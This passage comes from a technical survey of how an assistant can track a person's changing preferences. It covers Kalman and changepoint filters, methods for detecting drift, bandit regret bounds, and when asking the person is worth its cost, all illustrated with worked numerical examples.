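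An assistant can also partly reset every preference. *ARCADE* (2025), which is about robot control, raises the old belief to a power between 0 and 1, as a forgetting factor does, but only under the hypothesis that a jump has happened. For a bell curve, a power of 0.1 multiplies the variance by ten and leaves the estimate unchanged. This suits someone whose new preference resembles the old one, but it would slow the filter down if the person had reversed their preference.

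*Bagel* (2026), a changepoint method for linear models, provides a way to write many of these rules in one form:

new value = old value + shift

The designer chooses a joint prior for the old value and the shift. If the old and new values are independent and each has variance s, the shift has variance 2s and a covariance of −s with the old value. A small shift variance keeps the new value close to the old one, and a shift variance of zero for some weights leaves them unchanged.

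The same form allows a directional reset, which restores uncertainty about a combination of weights. After a run of direct choices in the coffee example, it would widen the belief about the difference between the clearance and speed weights and leave the belief about their sum unchanged, much as *PEARL* adds uncertainty along the features of a surprising answer. But this assumes that any gain in one weight comes with an equal loss in the other. If the coffee drinker's speed weight rises by 2.2 and nothing else changes, the filter will raise it by only 1.1 and lower the clearance weight by 1.1. It will predict choices between the two familiar paths correctly, but its low clearance weight will lead to too little care around the laptop when speed isn't at stake.

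Testing a partial or directional reset would require people who change one preference and keep others. *RPMem* (2026) includes a demonstration with a language model that stores what it learns about a user in extra model weights. Replacing one stored preference, about materials for learning Python, changed the model's recommendation from audiobooks to printed books and left its answer about car rental unchanged. This is a single constructed case, and the system is not a Bayes filter, but it shows that a learned memory can change one preference without disturbing another.

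### Going back to an earlier preference

A run-length filter treats a return to an old preference as a change to a new one. If the chatbot user goes back to short answers after a month of long ones, the reset rule starts again from the uniform prior, even though the assistant had already learned this preference well. A hidden Markov model would identify the return, but only if the old preference were among its states.

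*When and Whom to Collaborate with in a Changing Environment* (Li, Wu and Wang, 2021) describes a recommender with a growing pool of preference models that all its users share. After the recommender detects a change, it looks for a model in the pool that fits the user's recent behaviour, and it can also create a new one. Before any new evidence, the chance of each existing model is proportional to how often users have adopted it, and the chance of a new model is proportional to a constant α. If users have adopted two models 30 and 15 times and α is 5, the chances are 60, 30 and 10 per cent. The recommender can therefore match a person to a taste it learned from somebody else, which saves time if people's tastes cluster but favours common tastes if they don't.

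A filter can also label every past choice as belonging to the current preference or not. The assistant could then reuse last winter's choices and ignore those from the spring. But 20 choices allow more than a million labelings, compared with about 20 run lengths, so any practical version has to discard nearly all the labelings.

*SPRInG* (2026) tests recall by switching users. Its language-model system adapts to one user's writing for two periods, receives a different user's data for the next two, and then returns to the first user. Its scores stayed close to those it got with an uninterrupted history, including after the return. But they had little room to fall, because in the final period the system with an uninterrupted history scored 0.349 on a measure of word overlap, against 0.298 for the base model.

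### Alarms from prediction errors

Recommender systems often use a simpler test. They check whether a model learned from older data still predicts recent behaviour, and they start again if it doesn't.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Contextual-Bandit Based Personalized Recommendation with Time-Varying User Interests*, do this separately for each item a system can recommend. For every item, the system keeps a window of the latest ω responses and fits a model to the responses from before the window. It signals a change if

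|average over the window of (predicted response − actual response)| ≥ δ

After an alarm, the system does a partial reset, rebuilding the item's model from the responses in the window. A second version also has weights shared by all items, which it keeps when one item changes.

With a window of three and δ = 0.5, this test would signal a change at the second long answer in the chatbot example. It needs no hazard rate and no prior for the new preference. But it gives only a yes or a no, and the designer has to choose ω and δ to balance fast detection against false alarms.

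The test can also miss a complete reversal, because positive and negative errors cancel. Suppose a user wants long answers about work and short ones about everything else, then swaps the two. If half the questions are about work, the model overestimates the appeal of long answers for those and underestimates it for the rest, so the average error stays near zero. Averaging the squared errors would avoid this cancellation, but ordinary noise also makes squared errors large.

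Xu and colleagues tested their method on a sample of visits to Yahoo's front page over ten days in 2009. Users clicked on its recommendations 2.7 per cent more often than on those the same method made without change detection. For the version with shared weights, the gain was 1.3 per cent. On music data with simulated changes, the gains were 2.0 and 2.4 per cent. The method beat an earlier change-detecting system by about 30 per cent on the Yahoo data. But that system used the same weights for every item, so most of the difference probably comes from modelling items separately.

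The Yahoo result also doesn't show that the system noticed any individual reader changing their mind, because each article's model covers all its readers. An alarm means the article's appeal to the audience has changed, perhaps because the news is old. Xu and colleagues prove that the average loss per recommendation shrinks towards zero if changes are rare enough, but their proof covers a modified version that resets every item after any alarm, not the partial reset they tested.

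### Alarms from a moving belief

Another approach is to compare successive beliefs. In *Inferring Non-Stationary Human Preferences for Human-Agent Teams*, Hughes, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) maintained a belief over reward parameters and updated it with estimates from short windows of a person's behaviour. Their method allowed for both gradual drift and sudden changes of intent, and signalled a change when successive beliefs differed greatly. In simulation, it tracked changing reward parameters and helped a robot improve its team's performance. It is an early example of changepoint detection applied directly to a person's reward parameter.

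A common measure of the difference between two beliefs is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σ new b(θ) × log(new b(θ) / old b(θ)), summed over all θ

The divergence is zero when the belief stays the same. In the hidden Markov example with κ = 0.95, three consecutive direct choices lowered the probability of type A from 0.974 to 0.809, then 0.539, then 0.277. The divergences for these updates are 0.23, 0.19 and 0.14. The first is the largest, even though a lapse is still much more likely than a change after one direct choice. A threshold on single updates would therefore be easiest to cross when the evidence for a change was weakest, which is a good reason to compare beliefs based on several observations.

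The belief also has to be able to change. A fixed-θ learner with odds of 3.5 billion to 1 hardly changes its belief after a contrary choice, so the divergence stays close to zero just when an alarm would be most useful. Estimates from short windows avoid this because each uses only a few choices instead of the whole record.

### One scheme for four families of method

*A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments* (Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues, 2024) describes BONE, a scheme that covers a wide range of adaptive filters. The designer specifies how observations depend on θ, what extra variable tracks change, and the prior on θ before the next observation, given that variable. The first of these corresponds to the choice model and can be the same for every method here. The families of methods differ in the other two.

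| Family | What the filter tracks about change | Belief before the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model | Which reward type the person has now | The weights of that type |
| Kalman filter | Nothing | The old belief, with q added to the variance |
| Forgetting factor | Nothing | The old belief, with the variance divided by λ |
| Changepoint detection | The run length | The old belief if the run continues, the prior if it ends |

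Implementing the filter also requires choosing how to approximate the belief about θ and how to weight the possible values of the extra variable. For example, a changepoint filter might keep every run length or only the most likely one.

Because the scheme separates the run length from the reset rule, a designer can change one without the other. Duran-Martin and colleagues use this to build a hybrid for both gradual drift and jumps. It keeps a single run length and computes ν, the probability that the run continues. If ν falls below a threshold, the filter resets fully to the prior, which has mean μ₀ and variance V₀. Otherwise it moves part of the way there:

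m⁻ = ν × m + (1 − ν) × μ₀, and P = ν² × V + (1 − ν²) × V₀

If the estimate is 3.2 with variance 0.1, and the prior has mean 2.0 and variance 1, a mild surprise that lowers ν to 0.94 moves the estimate only to 3.13 but doubles its variance to 0.20. The next observation therefore has more influence.

### Which methods did best

Duran-Martin and colleagues compared the hybrid with a changepoint filter that resets fully, a filter with constant process noise, and a filter that moves towards the prior by an amount it estimates from the data. The changepoint filter kept only one run length, except where stated otherwise. None of the tasks involved a person's preferences.

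The hybrid did best under gradual change. In one simulation, two weights rotated by five degrees at every step, and the hybrid made significantly fewer errors than the changepoint filter. Keeping more run lengths improved the changepoint filter, but it still did worse than the hybrid. A simulated choice among ten options whose rewards followed random walks gave similar results.

When the reward parameter usually moved in small steps but had a 1 per cent chance of jumping each time, the hybrid did about as well as the two gradual filters, and the changepoint filter that kept only one run length did worst. However, the changepoint filter beat the hybrid when it kept more than three run lengths and used a well-chosen hazard rate. Its poor result in the main comparison therefore came from discarding all but one run length, a shortcut that saves memory and isn't part of the original method.

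The hybrid also had the lowest error on several years of electricity demand data. After the Covid lockdown of March 2020, it and the filter with constant process noise adapted fastest. Before the lockdown, when demand followed a daily cycle, the changepoint filter had been resetting about twice a day. Afterwards it detected no more jumps, so it stopped resetting and adapted slowly. Duran-Martin and colleagues suggest that the changes were not abrupt enough for it to detect.

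A filter can predict well without dating jumps correctly. In a test where the curves joined up at each jump, the hybrid predicted best but detected far fewer jumps than there were. A changepoint filter that bases its starting belief after a jump on the previous run counted the jumps much more accurately but predicted worse. An assistant can tolerate wrong dates if it only has to choose the right path, but it needs correct ones if it asks "have you changed your mind?"

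The experiments don't show which family is best when all the changes are abrupt. In the only test with unrelated jumps and no drift, Duran-Martin and colleagues compared a fixed-θ learner, an ordinary changepoint filter and a version that resists outliers, but no Kalman filter or hybrid. The data contained occasional extreme errors. The ordinary changepoint filter treated many of these as jumps and kept resetting. The outlier-resistant version, which gives less weight to observations far from its prediction, did best. It gives an error of 4 half the usual weight and an error of 12 a tenth.

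A choice between two answers has no extreme values to discount, but a lapse by the user can mislead the filter in the same way, especially after a consistent record of choices. In the chatbot example, the user chose one long answer after 100 short ones, which raised the probability of a change to 0.34. If the choice model assumes that the user picks at random one time in ten, the same choice raises the probability to only about 0.08.

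## How quickly should the belief react, and can the data set the pace?

Every filter described so far has a setting that controls its pace: the process noise q, the forgetting factor λ, the staying probability κ or the hazard rate H. The worked examples used convenient values. A designer who knows how fast a person drifts and how noisy the evidence is can find the best pace with a short calculation. An assistant usually knows neither, so it has to estimate both from the evidence it already uses to track the person.

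### The tracking error of a fixed gain

Consider again the coffee drinker who sets a dial each morning, and a filter that always moves its estimate by the same fraction K of each surprise. Let e be the gap between the true weight and the estimate. With w for the weight's overnight movement and v for the dial's error, as before, the gap after the update is

new e = (1 − K) × (e + w) − K × v

The old gap, the movement and the error are independent, so their variances add. Once the tracking error E (the average squared gap) has settled, it is the same before and after each round:

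E = (1 − K)² × (E + q) + K² × r

Solving for E gives

E = [(1 − K)²q + K²r] / [K(2 − K)]

As the gain rises, the error from lag (the q term) shrinks and the error from noise (the r term) grows. The table uses q = 0.01 and r = 1.

| Gain K | Error from lag | Error from noise | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.493 | 0.005 | 0.498 |
| 0.05 | 0.093 | 0.026 | 0.118 |
| 0.095 | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.095 |
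| 0.2 | 0.018 | 0.111 | 0.129 |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.333 | 0.337 |

The Kalman filter settles at a gain of 0.095, and no other fixed gain has a lower error. Halving or doubling this gain raises the error by only about 30 per cent. Since the best gain is roughly proportional to the square root of q, a designer can misjudge q by a factor of four and still track nearly as well. A hundredfold mistake in q makes the gain about ten times too large or too small and the error about five times as large.

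Even with the best gain, the tracking error stays near √(q × r). If the assistant learns from choices the person makes with 75 per cent consistency, r is effectively 5.3 and the lowest possible error is about 0.23. Only better or more frequent evidence can reduce this error.

The formula uses only the variance of w, so it also applies to jumps. A person whose weight jumps up or down by 2.2 about once every 484 days has an average q of 0.01, and the best fixed gain is again 0.095. The average error is also still 0.095, but the error is about 0.05 for long periods and much larger for a short time after each jump. A filter that can change its gain does better for such a person, and how well it does depends on how soon it detects the jump.

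### Delay and false alarms

A detector that reacts to weaker evidence notices jumps sooner but raises more false alarms. A classical result in statistics gives the shortest average delay that any detector can achieve when false alarms are rare:

delay ≈ log(average time between false alarms) / information per observation

The information per observation is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions of the person's choices after and before the jump. In the coffee example, each choice is 3 to 1 evidence for or against a change. After a change to type B, three in four choices favor a change, so the information per choice is 0.75 × log 3 − 0.25 × log 3, or 0.549. If the designer accepts one false alarm per 1,000 choices, the delay is (log 1,000)/0.549, or about 12.6 choices.

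The formula is only approximate at false-alarm rates like this one. A simple detector called CUSUM (short for cumulative sum) shows how far off it is. CUSUM keeps a score that starts at zero, goes up by one for each direct choice and down by one for each detour, and never falls below zero. It signals a change when the score reaches a threshold. For a given rate of false alarms, no other rule has a shorter worst-case average delay.

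| Threshold | Average choices between false alarms | Average choices to detect a change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 232 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 716 | 9.0 |
| 6 | 2,172 | 11.0 |

At one false alarm per 1,000 choices, the delay is therefore closer to ten choices than to 12.6. The formula does correctly predict that making false alarms three times rarer adds two choices to the delay.

The quality of the evidence matters more than the threshold. Suppose the two paths were more alike, so that a careful person took the detour 60 per cent of the time and a hurried person 40 per cent. The information per choice would fall to 0.081, and the formula would give a delay of 85 choices for the same false-alarm rate. If the split were 90 to 10 instead, the delay would be about four choices. An assistant that can choose its questions may gain more from asking a revealing one than from improving the threshold.

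### What an assistant can guarantee without a drift model

The tracking-error formula needs q, and CUSUM needs a description of how the person will choose after the jump. Researchers have studied how well a system can do with weaker assumptions in multi-armed bandit problems, where the system repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only that option's reward. The system's regret is the total reward it loses compared with an oracle that always picks the option that is currently best.

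Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, let the average rewards change gradually, in jumps or at a varying rate. They limit only the total change, which must stay within a variation budget V. With N options and T rounds, they prove that the worst-case regret of any policy is at least of the order

(N × V)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

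The proof uses a difficult case in which one option is better than the others by a small amount ε, and that option is picked at random for each block of Δ rounds. Within a block, a system cannot reliably detect a difference of about 1/√Δ. If ε is that size, the system loses about √Δ per block, or about T/√Δ over all T/Δ blocks. Shorter blocks increase the total loss, but each change of the best option uses up ε of the budget V. The shortest blocks that fit the budget last about (T/V)^(2/3) rounds, which makes the total loss about V^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

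A simple policy comes close to this limit by running a standard bandit algorithm and restarting it from scratch after a fixed number of rounds. With two options, a budget of 3 and 5,000 rounds, Besbes and colleagues' formula gives a restart about every 157 rounds. In their simulations with a fixed budget, regret grew as T to the power 0.70, close to the predicted 0.67. When the budget grew with √T, regret grew somewhat faster than predicted over the lengths simulated, with a power of 0.92 instead of 0.83.

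The policy needs both V and T in advance, and it receives a reward after every round. The guarantee therefore still depends on assumptions, because the designer must supply V instead of q.

The result also shows when tracking cannot become perfect. If a person's weights follow a random walk, their total movement, and therefore V, grows in proportion to T. The regret does too, so the average loss per round never falls to zero. Likewise, in the dial example, the best filter's tracking error stays at 0.095 however long it runs. A fixed number of jumps is easier to handle. Besbes and colleagues cite policies whose regret in that case grows with √T. For a million rounds, √T is 1,000, while T^(2/3) is 10,000.

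In the worst case, how a system forgets seems to matter less than how fast it forgets. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) shows that periodic restarts, a sliding window and a discount factor all achieve the best possible order of regret. Their regret can still differ by a constant factor, which could matter to a person who uses the assistant every day.

*Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) removes the need to know the budget. Its algorithm, BOB, divides time into blocks and uses a second bandit algorithm to choose the length of the memory window for each block. In a simulation with an unknown budget that grew with the length of the run, BOB's regret was much smaller than that of an ordinary sliding-window algorithm. BOB sets the pace by comparing the rewards from different window lengths, so an assistant that never sees rewards needs another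 way to compare them.

### Separating drift from noise

The dial readings themselves contain information about q and r. Two successive readings differ because the weight has moved and because each reading has its own error:

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = wₜ + vₜ − vₜ₋₁

The variance of this difference is q + 2r. Neighbouring differences also share one dial error, with opposite signs. If Tuesday's reading is too high by chance, the step from Monday to Tuesday is too high and the step from Tuesday to Wednesday is too low. The covariance of neighbouring differences is therefore −r, and drift adds nothing to it. This gives both noises:

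r = −covariance

q = variance + 2 × covariance

With q = 0.01 and r = 1, the variance is 2.01 and the covariance is −1. The drift is estimated from the small difference between two much larger numbers, so chance variation easily hides it. Reducing the standard error of q to the size of q would take about 81,000 readings, or more than 200 years at one reading each morning.

Maximum likelihood needs far fewer. It runs the Kalman filter with many values of q and r and keeps the pair that gives the actual readings the highest probability. This uses comparisons over long periods, in which drift accumulates and dial errors do not. Readings 100 days apart differ with a variance of 100q + 2r = 3, and drift accounts for a third of that. For slow drift and a long record of n readings,

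standard error of q / q ≈ √(8 / (K × n))

where K is the best gain. In the dial example, about 330 readings bring the standard error down to half of q, and about 1,300 bring it down to a quarter. Choices with 75 per cent consistency carry less information, so reaching half of q takes about 750 of them, or two years of daily coffee. Slower drift takes longer to measure, because K is smaller.

A rough estimate of q is enough to set a good gain. After 330 readings, the estimated gain is typically within about 0.023 of 0.095, and an error of that size hardly affects the tracking. An assistant that observes several choices a day could therefore learn within months how quickly to update its belief, if the person's errors are independent from one choice to the next.

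### When the person's errors persist

People's errors often persist. Someone who is tired or worried may make unusual choices for a week, and the calculation above would count this as drift.

Suppose the coffee drinker's true weight never changes, so q is 0. The dial error is the sum of independent daily noise with a variance of 0.9 and a mood with a variance of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.9 from one day to the next. The successive differences then have a variance of 1.82 and a covariance of −0.901, so the formulas give r = 0.90 and q = 0.018. The filter would use a gain of about 0.13 and follow the mood, although the person still wants the same thing.

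More readings would only make the assistant more confident in the wrong answer. A constant weight seen through a lasting mood produces the same pattern of readings as a weight that moves away from its mean and comes back. To tell them apart, the assistant needs another kind of evidence, such as what the person thinks of a decision once the mood has passed. Even then, the designer has to decide whether a mood is an error or something the assistant should serve.

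If the person tends to overcorrect, setting the dial too low the day after setting it too high, the differences become more negatively correlated, so the formulas overestimate r and can hide real drift. A dial that always reads 0.5 too high leaves the differences unchanged, so the estimates of q and r are correct, but the estimated weight is 0.5 too high whatever the gain.

### Checking the surprises

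An assistant can also test whether its current pace is right without estimating q and r. If a Kalman filter's model is correct, its surprises average zero, have the variance the filter predicts (P + r), and are uncorrelated with one another. In the dial example, that variance is 1.105.

A gain of 0.01 makes the filter too slow, and its surprises have a variance of 1.51. A gain of 0.5 makes it too fast, with a variance of 1.35. Both variances indicate a problem, but we need the correlation between successive surprises to tell whether to speed the filter up or slow it down. At a gain of 0.01, the correlation is +0.33, because a filter that lags behind the person keeps missing in the same direction. At 0.5, it is −0.24, because the filter follows each dial error and then has to move back.

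It takes about 40 readings to distinguish a correlation of 0.33 from chance, and about 70 for −0.24. If the gain is wrong by a factor of two, the correlation is only about 0.07 in either direction and takes around 800 readings to detect. The check therefore detects the more harmful errors in the gain quickly, and the errors it misses are mainly ones that do little harm.

With yes-or-no choices, the corresponding test is calibration. On mornings when the robot predicts a detour with probability 0.75, the person should take the detour about three times in four, and the exceptions should not cluster. These tests have the same weakness as the estimates of q and r, because a lasting mood or a jump also produces surprises in the same direction.

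### Running several paces at once

A filter bank runs several filters with different gains on the same evidence. After each reading, it multiplies each filter's weight by the probability that filter gave to the reading, then rescales the weights to add up to one. The combined estimate is the weighted average of the filters' estimates. In Duran-Martin and colleagues' scheme, the gain would be the extra variable that tracks change.

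Suppose a bank has three filters, with gains of 0.01, 0.095 and 0.5, and each uses the right variance for its own surprises. In the dial example, the odds of the middle filter over the slow one reach 100 to 1 after about 30 readings on average, and its odds over the fast one reach that level after about 47. Reaching the same odds for the best gain over one half or twice its size would take about 370 readings. A bank doesn't need many filters, because a gain that is wrong by a factor of two raises the mean squared error by only 30 per cent. With gains of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.32, some filter would be within a factor of two of any best gain between 0.01 and 0.64.

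*A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* applies the idea to jumps by replacing the changepoint filter's growing list of run lengths with a few simple learners, each with its own constant learning rate. After a jump, the fast learner predicts better and gets more weight. The weight shifts back to the slower learners as evidence about the new preference accumulates.

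A bank of filters can also become slow to react, like the learner that assumes θ is fixed. If a person's preferences barely move for several years, the weight of the fast filters becomes tiny. When the person then has a child or changes jobs, the fast filters regain weight only after many poorly predicted observations. The designer can prevent this by treating the gains like the reward types of a hidden Markov model, with a small chance of switching at each step. This adds another parameter that the designer must choose or learn, the probability that the gain stays the same from one step to the next.

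### Learning the hazard rate

Wilson, Nassar and Gold (2010), in *Bayesian Online Learning of the Hazard Rate in Change-Point Problems*, extend the changepoint filter so that it learns H as well. The simplest version, as Mellor and Shapiro describe it, assumes a constant H and counts jumps. After a jumps in t steps, the estimated chance of another jump at the next step is

H = (a + 1) / (t + 2)

With two jumps in 100 steps, this gives 3/102, or about 0.03. The filter cannot observe the jumps, so it keeps a probability for every combination of run length and number of past jumps. After 100 choices there are about 5,000 combinations, compared with about 100 run lengths when H is known. Mellor and Shapiro again discard unlikely combinations to keep the number manageable.

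The data can set H only if they contain enough jumps. A person who changes once per 100 choices jumps about four times in 400, and an estimate from four events has a standard error of about half its value, even if the filter dates every jump correctly. Giving each preference its own hazard rate, as one version of Mellor and Shapiro's method does for each option, leaves fewer jumps for each estimate. An assistant that has served someone for only a few months may have seen no jumps, so it would do better to start from the rate among its other users.

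A rough value of H is also good enough for many purposes, because the delay depends on the logarithm of H. In the coffee example, if H is set ten times too low, the filter needs about four extra choices' worth of evidence to detect that the person has changed.

### Inferring both noises at once

Fixed estimates of q and r are not enough when the pace of drift changes. Piray and Daw (2020), in *A simple model for learning in volatile environments*, propose a Kalman filter that also updates its estimate of q after every observation. The filter raises this estimate when the tracked quantity seems to have moved further than expected, and lowers it otherwise. Neuroscientists call q volatility and r stochasticity.

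People adjust their learning in a similar way. Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007), in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, asked 18 people to choose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle, only one of which would be rewarded. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75 per cent of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, one colour was correct 80 per cent of the time, and that colour switched every 30 or 40 trials. Half the participants had the phases in reverse order. People gave more weight to the latest outcome in the volatile phase, and their average learning rates were within one standard error of those of a Bayesian learner that inferred the volatility.

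That Bayesian learner predicted 87 per cent of people's choices, according to a supplementary table by Behrens and colleagues, compared with 85 per cent for a model with one fitted learning rate per person and 86 per cent for a model with a separate rate for each phase. The differences are small, but the Bayesian learner had no learning rate to fit. The experiment shows that a learner can infer a useful pace from a few hundred yes-or-no outcomes, but it does not measure how fast anyone's preferences change, because the people in it were tracking a changing game.

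The experiment varied the volatility but hardly varied the noise. Piray and Daw (2021) argue in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity* that such designs cannot show which of the two a learner is responding to. More volatility and more noise both make outcomes harder to predict, but they call for opposite responses. Volatility raises the correlation between successive outcomes (the autocorrelation), while noise lowers it, for much the same reason that the successive differences of the dial readings separate q from r.

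Their model infers both q and r, which can change over time. It uses a particle filter for the pair and runs an exact Kalman filter for each guess. They tested it on simulated random walks with two levels of volatility and two of noise. The table shows the gain that a Kalman filter with the true values would settle at.

| | Noise r = 1 | Noise r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility q = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
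| Volatility q = 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The model's learning rate correctly rose with volatility and fell with noise. Piray and Daw then removed the model's ability to estimate one of the two. Without an estimate of noise, the model attributed extra noise to faster change, so it learned faster when it should have slowed down. Removing the volatility estimate had the opposite effect, because the model then attributed faster change to noise and learned more slowly when it should have sped up. *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* reports the same reversals in simulations of 200 trials.

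A robot could easily confuse noise in the dial readings with drift in the reward parameter. Suppose it assumes that r is always 1 and sets q to match the variance of the differences between successive readings. The coffee drinker then becomes distracted, and r rises to 1.5 while q stays at 0.01. The robot will infer a q of 1.01 and raise its gain from 0.095 to 0.62, when the best gain has fallen to 0.078. Its tracking error will be about 0.68 instead of 0.12. If the robot instead assumes that q is always 0.01 and fits r to the variance, then when the true q rises to 0.1, it will lower its gain slightly, to 0.093, when it should raise it to 0.27.

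Piray and Daw argue that people with anxiety do something similar, underestimating noise and treating bad luck as a sign that the world has changed. They also point to experiments in which normal rats learned faster after a sudden change in what a cue predicted, while rats with amygdala damage learned more slowly after the change than without it. Their model reproduces this if it assumes that the damage prevents a rat from estimating volatility. They chose that assumption to explain the result, so the match is suggestive but doesn't test the model.

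Two differences make joint inference harder for an assistant. First, Piray and Daw point out about experiments with binary rewards that a yes-or-no outcome has no separate noise level, because its probability fixes its variance. An assistant that learns from choices would instead have to infer how consistently the person chooses, which in the Boltzmann model depends on the size of θ and can itself drift. Second, the simulated walks moved very fast relative to their noise. At those settings, maximum likelihood would need roughly 40 to 90 observations to reduce the standard error of q to half of q's value, compared with 330 for the coffee drinker's dial and 750 for their choices.

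## What does a wrong drift prior do to the help a person gets?

Estimating a coffee drinker's process noise, q, even roughly takes about 750 daily choices, so an assistant will often serve someone for months with a wrong value. How much the error matters depends on how the assistant uses its belief about the person's reward parameter. A poor estimate can still lead to the right action, and an assistant that tracks its own uncertainty can ask the person what they want.

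### Two filters with the wrong process noise

Suppose the dial now reports θ, how much better the detour is for the person than the direct path. The robot takes the detour when its estimate of θ is positive and the direct path when the estimate is negative. The true values are q = 0.01 and r = 1. A slow filter assumes q = 0.0001 and a fast filter assumes q = 1, so each is wrong by a factor of 100.

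| Filter | Assumed q | Gain K | Reported variance | Real tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.50 |
| Correct | 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| Fast | 1 | 0.618 | 0.62 | 0.45 |

The assumed q determines the gain K, and the reported variance is K × r. Putting the true q into the tracking-error formula gives the real error. The slow filter's typical reported error is 0.1, but its typical real error is 0.7. The fast filter is almost as inaccurate, but its reported uncertainty is slightly too high.

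Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) describe the general pattern in *Bias-Variance Trade-off in Kalman Filter-Based Disturbance Observers*, drawing on earlier work. If the assumed process noise is too high or too low, the real error is larger than the best achievable. The reported error is larger than the real error when the assumed noise is too high, and smaller than even the best achievable error when it is too low.

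The two wrong filters also lead to mistakes about equally often. When θ is 0.3, the robot takes the wrong path on 34 per cent of mornings with the slow filter and 33 per cent with the fast filter, compared with 17 per cent with the correct filter. But the person would experience these mistakes very differently. With the slow filter, the robot can take the wrong path for months, because an error in the estimate takes about 69 readings to halve. The fast filter halves an error in less than a day, so the robot keeps switching between paths.

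### When is a question worth its price?

Now let the robot pay 0.1, in the same units as θ, to ask the person and get a perfect answer. Suppose its estimate m is 0.3. Without asking, it takes the detour. If the answer shows that θ is negative, it takes the direct path instead and gains the size of θ, and otherwise the answer changes nothing. Averaged over a bell curve with standard deviation s, the gain is

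value of a perfect answer = s × φ(m/s) − |m| × Φ(−|m|/s)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to the left of a point. The same quantity is the robot's average loss if it acts without asking.

| Filter | Value it computes | Real value | Asks at a price of 0.1? | Range of estimates where it asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.00004 | 0.16 | No | None |
| Correct | 0.03 | 0.03 | No | −0.05 to 0.05 |
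| Fast | 0.19 | 0.14 | Yes | −0.60 to 0.60 |

An assistant using the slow filter should ask the person but doesn't. It wouldn't ask even if its estimate were exactly zero, because it would then value a perfect answer at only 0.04. An assistant using the correct filter acts, and loses 0.03 on average.

An assistant using the fast filter asks the person, which is the right decision given how uncertain its estimate is. But the filter puts about 94 per cent of the weight on the last three dial readings, discarding earlier evidence that would have made the question unnecessary. For someone whose θ stays near 0.3, the assistant asks on 58 per cent of mornings with the fast filter, compared with 8 per cent with the correct one.

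### Stale confidence

A person can also correct the robot without being asked. Suppose the estimate is 0.3 and the person says that the direct path is better by 0.7, with an error variance of 0.1. The correct filter moves its estimate 51 per cent of the way to −0.7, reaching −0.21, and the robot switches paths. The slow filter moves 9 per cent of the way, to 0.21, and the robot takes the detour again. The person would have to repeat the correction five times before the slow filter's estimate turned negative. Given the real error in its estimate, the slow filter should have moved about 84 per cent of the way the first time.

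*Mitigating Overconfidence in Nonlinear Kalman Filters via Covariance Recalibration* (2024) describes the same effect, in which too small a variance keeps a filter from correcting itself later. It also gives a reason to expect overconfidence even when q is right. Nonlinear filters compute their gain from an approximation near the predicted value, then update the variance as if that gain were optimal. A filter that learns from choices by approximating the S-curve with a straight line has this problem, and a low q makes it worse.

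### Chasing noise and pestering

With the fast filter, the robot accepts corrections readily but soon stops relying on them. Suppose the robot asks, learns that θ is exactly 0.3, and the next morning's dial also reads 0.3. The filter assumes θ typically moves by 1 overnight, so its variance is already back to 0.5. A second question seems to be worth 0.16, so the robot asks again. With the correct filter, the variance that morning is about 0.01, and the robot acts on yesterday's answer.

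People seem to want an assistant to act on clear preferences and check ambiguous ones. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, showed annotators 500 dialogues in five languages and asked which reply they preferred. When the user had stated a preference and nothing contradicted it, 90 per cent of the choices went to a reply that acted on it. When the evidence had become ambiguous, 8.5 per cent did. Most of the rest split almost evenly among replies that checked the old preference, replies that asked for more information, and replies that offered options without committing to one. The annotators judged single replies in other people's conversations, so the study doesn't show how many questions someone would tolerate from their own assistant over a month.

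Dey and colleagues also found that eight language models behaved more like the slow filter. The models' main strategy was to act on the old preference in 59 per cent of replies when the evidence was ambiguous, and in 52 per cent after the user had revised the preference. But a wrong belief about drift may not be the cause. When the same models chose among four written replies, two of which were acceptable, they picked an acceptable one more than 80 per cent of the time in both situations. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) report a similar gap between retrieving newer evidence about a user and acting on it.

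### How long an answer lasts

So far the robot has valued an answer only for the next choice. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, point out that this misses preferences that matter a little on many occasions. In their example, a web assistant incurs a penalty of 0.15 for asking about a traveller's preferred seat, and the answer improves each booking by 0.05. An assistant that looks only at the current task will never ask, because the penalty is larger than the gain from one booking. Over four bookings, though, the answer is worth 0.20, which is more than the penalty.

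This sum assumes that the preference survives all four bookings. If it survives from one booking to the next with staying probability κ, and an outdated answer is worth nothing, the expected value is

0.05 × (1 + κ + κ² + κ³)

With κ = 0.8, this is 0.148, slightly less than the penalty for asking. If the bookings continue indefinitely, the value is 0.05/(1 − κ), so asking is worthwhile only if κ is above two thirds.

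A wrong κ can therefore cause an error in either direction. If the true κ is 0.9, the answer is worth 0.50 over time, but an assistant that assumes 0.6 values it at 0.125 and never asks. If the true κ is 0.6, an assistant that assumes 0.99 values the answer at 5.0, so it gives up 0.15 to get an answer worth 0.125. It then keeps booking the old seat after the traveller's preference has changed.

An assistant that assumes too much drift is less sure about today's choice, so it asks more about that, as the fast filter does. But it also expects every answer to go out of date soon, so it asks less about preferences that would have been useful to know for years.

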